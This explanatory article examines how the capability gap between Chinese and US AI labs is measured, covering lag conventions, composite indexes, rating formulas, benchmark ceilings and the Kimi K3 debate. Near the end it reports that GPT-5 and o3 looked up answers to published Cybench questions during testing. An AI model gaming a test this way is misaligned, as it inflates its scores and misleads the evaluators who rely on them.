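# Measuring the capability gap between Chinese and US AI labs in text, image and voice

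## What it means for one AI lab to trail another

The most capable general-purpose AI models come mostly from companies in the United States and China. People call these companies labs, whether they are start-ups or divisions of a large firm. American labs have led on most broad measures of ability since 2023. Researchers, journalists and governments disagree about how large that lead is and whether it still exists. They usually state the gap in months, and published estimates range from a few weeks to more than a year. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people measured.

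Two 2026 estimates of how far Chinese labs trail American ones differ widely, but they could both be correct because they cover different models and use different measures. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, on nine tests in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American leaders. In July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, had caught up with models that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago". That claim rests on rankings by Arena, a site where people vote between the outputs of competing models. The two estimates were published eleven weeks apart, and labs in both countries released new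 models in that time.

The measured gap can depend on the test, even for the same model in the same month. In July, Kimi K3 beat every American model in Arena's ranking for building web pages. That month, British and American government testers also had it attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the overall ability of that model, from another Chinese lab, to an American model about six months older and its hacking ability to one about four months older.

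### Labs, countries and open weights

The simplest way to compare two labs is to compare their best models. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, listed the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given it and its rivals. Kimi scored 55, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 each. Moonshot therefore trailed Anthropic by three points on that index that day and led OpenAI and Google by two.

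Comparing countries by their best models would show China trailing by three points. That is correct, but it leaves out that two of the three leading American labs scored below the best Chinese model. When there are several tests, the comparison can also mislead because the best Chinese score on each may come from a different company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that Chinese competition works this way, with dozens of firms building competitive models and each possibly beating its American counterpart at something different. If so, a "Chinese frontier" assembled from the best result on every test could describe a range of skills that no single Chinese lab has.

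Writers also compare open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and outsiders reach it through an app or a programming interface (an API). The open-closed lag is not interchangeable with the Chinese-American lag, even though the best-known Chinese models are open and the strongest American ones are closed. The research group Epoch AI has measured both on its own index of general ability. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, while open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Because the two averages cover different periods, the difference between them can't be attributed entirely to the type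 of comparison.

The gap between Chinese and US models differs from the gap between open-weight and closed models because each country has both kinds. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, while OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and Google those of Gemma 4. In December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Kimi K3.1 Pro in China and Amazon's Ergo in the United States. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best closed models of 93 days earlier, and Ergo those of 177 days earlier. Among open-weight models alone, the United States therefore trails China by about three months.

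A model can also change from closed to open. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights on 4 November, and during those days the most capable Kimi was a closed Chinese model. Raschka, who measures the lag of open-weight models, dates the release to 4 November and gets a lag at release of 64 days. Someone measuring the lag of Chinese models would date it to 23 October and get 52 days. Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* combine differences in country and type of access, so the reader can't tell how much of the four months is due to each.

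The table below lists the main labs and their flagship models in early December 2026. The American entries follow *AI #197* (Raschka and Mowshowitz, 2026), which calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. Most of the Chinese entries come from the survey in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

| Lab | Country | Flagship model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
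| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 | Closed |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | Open weights since 1 December |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights since 4 November |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Open weights |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 | Open weights |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-Max | Previewed in July |

The list omits many labs that build models, including Meta, Nvidia and xAI in the United States and ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax in China. ByteDance matters more than its absence from a table of general-purpose models suggests, because its Seedance model is among the strongest video generators.

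### Score gaps and lags

The frontier is the best score that any model in a stated set had reached on a stated test by a given date. The set needs stating because labs have models they haven't released. Raschka counts only models the public could use, and notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Three quantities describe how far a follower is from the frontier. To see how they differ, suppose that in January the leading lab scores 60 on a test and gains 6 points a month, while a second lab scores 48 and gains 4 points a month.

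- The score gap is the difference on the same day: 12 points.
- The backward lag is how long ago the leader first had the follower's present score. The leader had 48 points in November, so this lag is two months.
- The forward lag is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present score. The second lab will have 60 points in April, so this lag is three months.

If both labs progress steadily, the backward lag is the score gap divided by the leader's speed, and the forward lag is the same gap divided by the follower's speed. If the follower were faster, the forward lag would be shorter than the backward lag. The example also shows that a lead can grow while both labs improve. By July the scores are 96 and 72, the gap has doubled to 24 points, and the lags have doubled to four and six months.

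Nearly all published figures are backward lags, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score, because the leader's past scores are on record and the follower's future ones have to be forecast. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's current score can be very different. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to Epoch AI's index in July 2026 and found a backward lag of about six months for China. On the same trend lines, Chinese models would need about 11 months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched that month, with a 90% band of under nine months to more than 14. If those trends hold, the six-month figure greatly understates the time China needs to catch up.

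### Why a lag is an interval

The leading labs' best public scores stay flat for weeks or months and then jump when a new model is released, rather than rising a few points every month. A trailing lab's score usually falls between the leading scores before and after one of these jumps.

On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and below Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. Anthropic's public models passed Kimi K3's level at some point between those two releases, so the backward lag is 37 to 49 days, or 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 used a preliminary score to place Kimi K3 between two American releases, which gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

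The range of possible lags widens when the leaders' releases are further apart. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes a set of 70 narrow hacking tests on which the UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. DeepSeek released its model in April 2026, so it was about five months behind measured from Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two, and about eight months behind measured from GPT-5.

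Analysts who want a single number have to choose a convention. Raschka uses the first closed model that matched or exceeded the follower, which always gives the short end of the interval. Using the last model that fell below the follower gives the long end. A third option is to draw a smooth line through each side's releases and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the distance is growing, but concedes that a line can hide a sudden break in the trend. For Kimi K3, the lines on Artificial Analysis's index give a gap of 2.9 months, well outside the interval of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Either Kimi K3 was an unusually good release, or the trend had broken and the older Chinese models that shape the line no longer indicated how good new ones would be, and one model isn't enough to tell which.

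A lag also goes out of date. Until the follower releases something better, its backward lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 on 3 December, though the model hadn't changed. Rankings go out of date quickly too. ABC News reported in mid-September that Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, from third in July.

### Modalities

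All the figures so far concern text and computer code. A modality is a form of input or output, such as text, images or speech. Understanding a modality means taking it in, such as by reading a chart or transcribing a recording, while generation means producing it, such as by drawing a picture or speaking a sentence. A model may do only one of these. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists text and images as that model's inputs and text as its only output. Testers can therefore compare the model with Claude or GPT on questions about photographs, but can't rank it among image generators.

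A missing ability should be treated differently from a weak one. A lab that has never released an image generator has no score in that modality, so its lag can't be reported in months. Labs also often put image, video or speech generation into separate models, so one model's list of outputs doesn't settle what its maker can do.

There is no good reason to assume that a lag measured on text also holds for images or voice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones on general ability in May 2026. In September the lag was about seven months on a test that asks models to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. These figures differ in date as well as modality, so they are only weak evidence that the lag varies by modality. Most widely quoted estimates could not have shown such a difference.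 CAISI's mathematics sets, for example, contain only problems without diagrams.

### Benchmarks and ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. Gaps between these percentages are hard to compare across benchmarks. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school-competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a gap of 1.4 points. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%, a gap of 36 points. The mathematics test was too easy to separate the two models. An average of such gaps depends mostly on how many easy tests it includes.

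Ratings are an attempt to get around this. The method comes from chess, where it carries the name of its inventor, Arpad Elo, and it turns the difference between two ratings into a probability. If one player's rating is higher than the other's by d points, the probability that the higher-rated player wins is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated player's chance to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%, which is odds of ten to one. In a ranking by votes, the players are two models, and a model wins when a voter prefers its output. In a test with right and wrong answers, the model's opponent is the task, which gets a difficulty rating on the same scale. A model whose rating equals a task's difficulty should solve it half the time.

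The same gap in ability can produce a large or small gap in success rates, depending on how hard the task is. In CAISI's ratings for spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.8% of the time, a difference of less than three points.

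The formula assumes that one number can describe a model. This is only roughly true, since GLM-5.2, for example, has a better standing in hacking than overall. Ratings also have margins of error. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, plus or minus 28, and the small American model GPT-5.4 mini 749, plus or minus 46. The two ranges overlap, and even if the 51-point lead is exact, it means winning only 57% of the time. The zero point of each scale is arbitrary, so only differences within one system are meaningful, and a score of 1,260 from CAISI can't be compared with a score of 1,260 from Arena's voters.

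## Composite indexes of text ability and the lag they imply

A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Many of the lag figures people quote for text come from two of these indexes, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the American leaders on a preliminary version of the ECI and about six weeks behind on the Intelligence Index. Most of this difference is probably due to the indexes using different tests and combining the results in different ways.

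### How Epoch AI calculates ECI

Averaging benchmark percentages is misleading when models haven't taken the same tests, because a model with results on three hard tests would look worse than one with results on three easy tests. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts the method to AI by treating each benchmark as a single question. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, ECI draws on 41 benchmarks. CAISI's ratings come from the same family of methods.

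In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, each model has an ability, C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

As with ratings, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's examples are WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid-pattern puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 140 to 150 ECI points should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI is better at separating two models that are both near 145. WeirdML is useful over a wider range, because going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of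 extra ability, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

An invented example shows how the method compares two models that have no test in common. Benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1. Model Y has taken both and scores 50% on A and 20% on B. Its ability therefore equals A's difficulty, and by the formula B is about 14 points harder than A. Model X has taken only A and scores 73%, which puts its ability about 10 points above A's difficulty. Model Z has taken only B and scores 50%, so its ability equals B's difficulty, about four points above X's ability. The comparison works only because Y took both tests, and it gets more reliable as more models take both.

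Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best predict the scores in its data. Many sets of values fit almost equally well, so it keeps a range of plausible ones for each model and publishes the average with a 90% interval. It also estimates how widely each benchmark's results scatter around its curve. A model is included once it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The fit doesn't use a model's developer, its release date or the computing power behind it, so it contains no assumption about how fast either country is improving.

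Finally, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum. A ten-point gain is supposed to mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale, though not the same practical benefit. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR when the index launched. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time.

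IRT removes the need to choose a weight for each benchmark by hand, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable and widely used. It leaves out rankings such as Arena's because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. A specialised model can score low on the ECI despite being very good in its own field, and a developer that tunes its model to popular benchmarks can get a score that is too high. Every new result changes the fit, so a model's ECI can shift slightly after publication even if nobody has tested that model again.

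### How Artificial Analysis calculates its index

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average, with weights chosen by the firm. Version 4.1 was current when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and other files of the kind professionals make (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Command-line tasks had 16%, simulated customer service for a bank 14%, and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam 12%. Six smaller components made up the rest. Together, the two agent tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and the two coding tests made up 58% of the index.

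Those weights have since changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists eight versions between June and November 2026. The latest, version 5.0.1, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The change is smaller than it looks, because 15 of the 25 points for science go to a set of tasks that models carry out on a command line. With those included, agent and coding tasks make up 60% of the weight.

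Replacing tests keeps the index useful as models improve. In June, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the leading models had become too good for it to separate them. But scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 55 in June, and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53 in October. Measuring the lag therefore requires scores from a single version, including scores for the older American models. Epoch AI keeps old benchmarks when it calculates ECI scores, so it can trace the gap back to 2023.

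AI models also do some of the grading. Panels of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the component for long workplace projects. Artificial Analysis uses panels to limit the effect of any one model's bias towards its own family. But all the graders are American, so if they share a bias towards one another's style, using a panel would not remove that bias.

Neither index provides much information about image or speech ability. Artificial Analysis calls its index primarily text-based and English-language. Models that can read images receive the pictures in some Humanity's Last Exam questions and the page images of long PDF documents, while other models receive only text. The firm tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. Epoch AI describes ECI as a measure of language model capability. Epoch's data include early image-reading models such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA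 but list no ECI for them, and its separate versions of the index cover software engineering and mathematics. Tests of image understanding can show whether one ability score also predicts performance on images.

### The seven-month average

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months. Every model that had held the top ECI score since 2023 was American. To calculate the average, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available on each day and measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better. It counted scores within one point as equal.

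The maximum lag, 14 months, ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. Epoch AI later found that GPT-4 had led the index for roughly a year, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Every other American lab was therefore also behind OpenAI for most of those 14 months. The maximum reflects OpenAI's lead over all other labs at least as much as the US lead over China, and it raises the average.

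The lag at the end of the period was also longer than the average. By mid-December no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, so the lag was eight months. The highest Chinese score was Qwen3-Max's 145.3, against 146.8 for o3. That difference is small compared with Qwen3-Max's 90% interval of 139.8 to 153.2, so there is a real chance that it had already caught o3 in September.

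The nearest later figures are in Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models between January and May 2026, which produced the four-month lag already mentioned. For that comparison, Epoch AI changed its rule for when an open model has caught up. It refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This rule counts near-ties as catching up. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

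The same data allow a rough update for China. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview (150.2) and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (149.9). Under the rule from 2025, it had caught up with the American frontier as it stood just before 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag was therefore five months when Kimi K2.6 came out and a little over six months by late May. Chinese labs seem to have been slightly closer to the frontier in spring 2026 than at the end of 2025, but the improvement is smaller than the drop from seven months to four between Epoch AI's two headline figures.

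A gap in ECI points can also be converted into months using the frontier's average rate of improvement. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, one point corresponds to about 26 days. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, or nearly seven months. This conversion ignores individual release dates, so it avoids the jumps in a day-by-day calculation, but it would be wrong if the frontier had recently sped up or slowed down.

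### The Kimi K3 calculation

scaling01 applied several methods to both indexes in the days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026.

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket between neighbouring American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Interpolation within the bracket | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Distance between trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
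| Forward lag to Mythos Preview's level | not calculated | 11 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, the bracket runs from the release of Claude Opus 4.8 to that of Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only a week old, also outscored Kimi K3, but it doesn't affect the bracket because Fable 5 had reached a higher level first.

Interpolation picks a single date within the bracket by assuming that the frontier climbed steadily from the lower model's score to the upper one's and finding when it would have passed the follower's score. Kimi K3 scored about a third of the way from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, so the interpolated date is about a third of the way through the 12 days between their releases, which gives a lag of 1.48 months. This figure is less precise than it looks, because Anthropic released nothing during those 12 days and the steady climb is only an assumption.

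For the trend estimate, scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves to the Artificial Analysis index, which can't go above 100, and straight lines to ECI. If these trends continue, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on ECI. Both forecasts go well past the data, so they are more useful as descriptions of the trend in July than as predictions.

Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 first estimated one from the model's Artificial Analysis score, using the relationship between the two indexes across earlier models, and got 158.3. A later calculation directly from Epoch AI and Moonshot benchmark results gave 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The direct figure is lower partly because Kimi K3 did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2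 Pro.

Kimi K3's estimated score of 155.5 was just above that of GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and well below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which implies a lag of 133 to 161 days (4.4 to 5.3 months). A change of less than half a point, well within the margin of error, would shift this whole range. In the scores Epoch AI had published in May, GPT-5.3-Codex had 155.9 points, slightly more than Kimi K3's estimate. On those figures, Kimi K3 would fall between GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, and its lag would be 5.3 to 7.1 months.

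Given the margin of error in Kimi K3's score, the ECI lag could be anywhere from under three months to over seven. If the true score were at the top of its interval, the first American models above it in May's data would be GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released 84 days before Kimi K3. If it were at the bottom, the first would be GPT-5.2 Pro, released more than seven months before. Even the low end of that range is longer than the bracket on the Artificial Analysis index, so error in Kimi K3's score is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement between the two indexes.

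The forward lag depends on more assumptions. Anthropic had published a score for Claude Mythos Preview only on its own version of ECI, and scaling01 converted it to 161 points on Epoch AI's scale, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The line through China's record models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. The 90% band around that date includes uncertainty in the line but not in the 161-point score. Moonshot's scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year, and at that rate each point of error in Mythos Preview's score would move the date by almost a month.

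Trend lines for individual labs reach 161 points earlier than the national line does. Moonshot's gets there in 8.6 months and Z.ai's in 8.8, both at the end of December 2026. The slope of such a line can depend heavily on one model. Anthropic's scores rise by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and by 18 without it.

### Why agent and coding tests shorten the lag

Kimi K3 is strong on the kinds of tasks that the Artificial Analysis index weights heavily. It was at or near the top in building web pages and in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, but months behind in advanced mathematics. Any index that gives more weight to these coding tasks will show a shorter lag.

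A hypothetical example shows how much the weighting of tests can change the measured lag. Suppose the leaders gain 2 points a month on every test, and a follower trails by 2 points on agent and coding tests and by 14 on everything else. Its lag is one month on the first group and seven on the second. If agent and coding tests have 58% of the weight, the follower's overall gap is 7 points and its lag is 3.5 months. If they have 30%, the same models give a gap of 10.4 points and a lag of 5.2 months.

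scaling01 regards ECI as the better measure of general ability for this reason, and thinks the Artificial Analysis index is better at showing everyday usefulness. That seems right about the finished ECI, but the preliminary score for Kimi K3 had a slant of its own. It rested on school-competition and research mathematics, science questions, factual recall, chess puzzles, Humanity's Last Exam and two agent tests. Web development and ordinary software engineering, where the model did best, were missing. Some of the results also came from Moonshot, which chose what to publish. A fuller set of tests could have moved the score in either direction.

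scaling01 suggests that Chinese labs may be strongest on agent and coding tasks because these skills suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with automatic scoring, and because popular public tests make obvious targets. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. As followers, they also have the advantage of knowing which approaches worked. If Chinese labs have mostly been training for the kind of task in the index, the index understates their lag on other work. But the short lag is the more relevant one for business if customers want models for coding and office tasks.

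### Why percentage gaps do not convert into months

Other sources give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that the gap between the two countries in Arena scores was shrinking (Rogelberg, 2026). Futurism quotes the Index as finding that the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. It also quotes the Index as finding that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. On ECI, no Chinese model led at any point in 2025. Both findings can be true because Arena's voters write their own prompts and choose the answer they prefer, while a high ECI score requires correct answers on hard benchmarks.

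A percentage of an Arena rating has no clear meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the leader has a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 39 points, and the leader would win 56% of its comparisons with the runner-up. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the leader would still win 56% of the time, but its lead would be about 8.6%.

Converting the 39-point gap into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' ratings had been rising. If the best American rating had been rising by 10 points a month, the lag would be about four months, and at 20 points a month it would be about two. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% gap with one of "17.5-31.6 percentage points" in May 2023. Dividing one figure by the other doesn't show how much of the gap has closed, because the earlier figure is a range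 in percentage points and the later one is a single percentage.

Percentages on an ordinary benchmark have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling. The table below uses the ECI formula with the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI. The follower is always 8 ECI points below the leader, and each row is about seven months later than the previous one.

| Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
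|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 137 | 48% | 15% | 33 points |
| 153 | 145 | 83% | 48% | 35 points |
| 161 | 153 | 96% | 83% | 13 points |
| 169 | 161 | 99% | 96% | 3 points |

In 14 months the gap in scores falls from 35 points to 3, although the follower hasn't caught up at all. In the last row the leader gets 0.7% of the answers wrong and the follower 3.6%, about five times as many, which is a large difference for someone who needs a long series of correct steps. Someone who saw only the last two columns of successive reports would wrongly conclude that the follower had nearly caught up.

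Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that this happens with any measure that has a ceiling. They consider two developers whose effective computing power, which includes improvements in hardware and algorithms, grows exponentially but at different rates. If performance P never falls as computing power rises and has an upper limit, then

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

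where C₀ is the computing power both start with, and b and a are the yearly growth factors of the faster and slower developer. Both approach the same limit, so the difference between them must vanish, however much more the first one spends. Without a limit, the difference usually vanishes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

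Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that ability, on the scale underlying indexes like ECI, rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. If that continues, the ability gap between two developers grows steadily as long as their computing power grows at different rates, even while their benchmark percentages converge. Their paper is about cheap and expensive models, but the result applies equally to Chinese labs with less computing power than American ones. Recent figures don't show the gap widening. The best American model was 8.7 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese one in December 2025, and in May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 ahead of Kimi K2.6. Five months is a short time to look for a trend, though, and ability doesn't depend only on growth in computing power.

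The appropriate measure depends on what someone wants from a model. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so the advantage of the best models shrinks for this engineer as all models approach 100% accuracy. The other wants to hand over the longest task a model can manage, and so keeps benefiting from better models.

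A backward lag calculated by bracketing avoids most of this problem because it depends only on which American models scored higher than the Chinese model and which scored lower. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that order, so the lag is about seven months in every row of the table. Interpolation and trend lines do depend on the scale. Bracketing can still go wrong near a ceiling, where small errors can reverse the order of two models. In the last row, a three-point error in one score would hide a seven-month lag.

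The ceiling doesn't seem to be the main reason for Kimi K3's short lag on the Artificial Analysis index, because the leaders scored only 56 to 60 out of 100 in June. When scaling01 stretched the top of the scale to undo the compression, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak progress than the American labs.

### Fedasiuk's case that China has caught up

Two days after the Kimi K3 announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes its main claim that the best Chinese models, which "conventional wisdom" had put six to eight months behind, were now behind by "something approaching a matter of weeks". Shen notes that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and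 GPT-5.5, and beat every American model in Arena's ranking for front-end code. Axios adds that it also beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking.

The claim is accurate on the Artificial Analysis index, where the lag is 37 to 49 days, or five to seven weeks. The dispute is about whether a result on that index justifies the report's title.

scaling01 thinks it doesn't, and objects first to the choice of tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested work with very long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, and there was little serious mathematics. Such a list can show that Kimi K3 was comparable to American models in coding. It can't show that it was better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5 beat it on most tests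 even here. The ECI estimate of four to five months points the same way, though with the wide margin of error described above.

Another objection concerns models that the public couldn't use. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for selected users in April, but its employees had access to a version from 24 February. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back still stronger models, and predicted that nobody would talk of catching up once GPT-6 and the next Fable appeared. ABC News reported that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September, which fits the prediction. But in the October scores that Willison listed from the same index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

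Critics and supporters also disagree about how Moonshot built Kimi K3. American labs have long attributed Chinese progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said that distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, agreed. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI has an interest in the opposite conclusion. scaling01 still thinks distillation accounts for some of the gains but can't say how much. The answer doesn't change the size of the gap in July, but it affects what to expect next, because a lab that relies on a rival's outputs will find it easier to follow the rival than to pass it.

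About a week before Kimi K3 launched, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 weakens that view but doesn't refute it, since The Decoder judged that the model matched Opus 4.8 and fell short of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Opus 4.8, but scaling01 cites indirect evidence that it has about half as many. If so, Moonshot needed a much bigger model to get slightly ahead of it.

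Fedasiuk and scaling01 are closer in their views on the importance of computing power. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports Fedasiuk's argument that the rivalry is becoming a competition over infrastructure. In its account, American export controls on chips have slowed China's expansion without stopping its AI development. scaling01 likewise points out that two countries with equally good models would not be equally powerful if one had many more advanced chips, because it could run more copies of its model and run them faster, an advantage neither index measures.

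## Tests kept from developers, set against developers' own scores

Developers can read the questions in many of the benchmarks behind these indexes, and Kimi K3's preliminary ECI relied partly on scores that Moonshot reported itself. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided some of these problems and found a lag of eight months, longer than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months. Secret questions probably explain part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from the skills each side tested and the conditions it ran the models under.

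### How published questions inflate scores

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text can include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

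If a model has memorised a share m of the questions and can solve a share p of the rest, its expected score is

score = m + (1 − m)p

Suppose a model has memorised 10% of a test's questions. If it can solve 95% of the others, its score rises by only half a point, to 95.5%, but if it can solve 20% of them, its score rises by 8 points, to 28%. Memorisation therefore inflates scores most on hard tests, which are the ones that separate the leading models.

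A developer can also raise a score without leaked answers, by training a model on tasks like those in a well-known test and keeping whatever changes improve the result. Some of the gain is real, since training on software bugs makes a model better at fixing them. But its score on that test will usually improve more than its performance on unfamiliar problems.

Models with internet access can also look up answers to published questions during a test. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had done this in three cases on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and that OpenAI's o3 had done it once. It found no such case among the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked.

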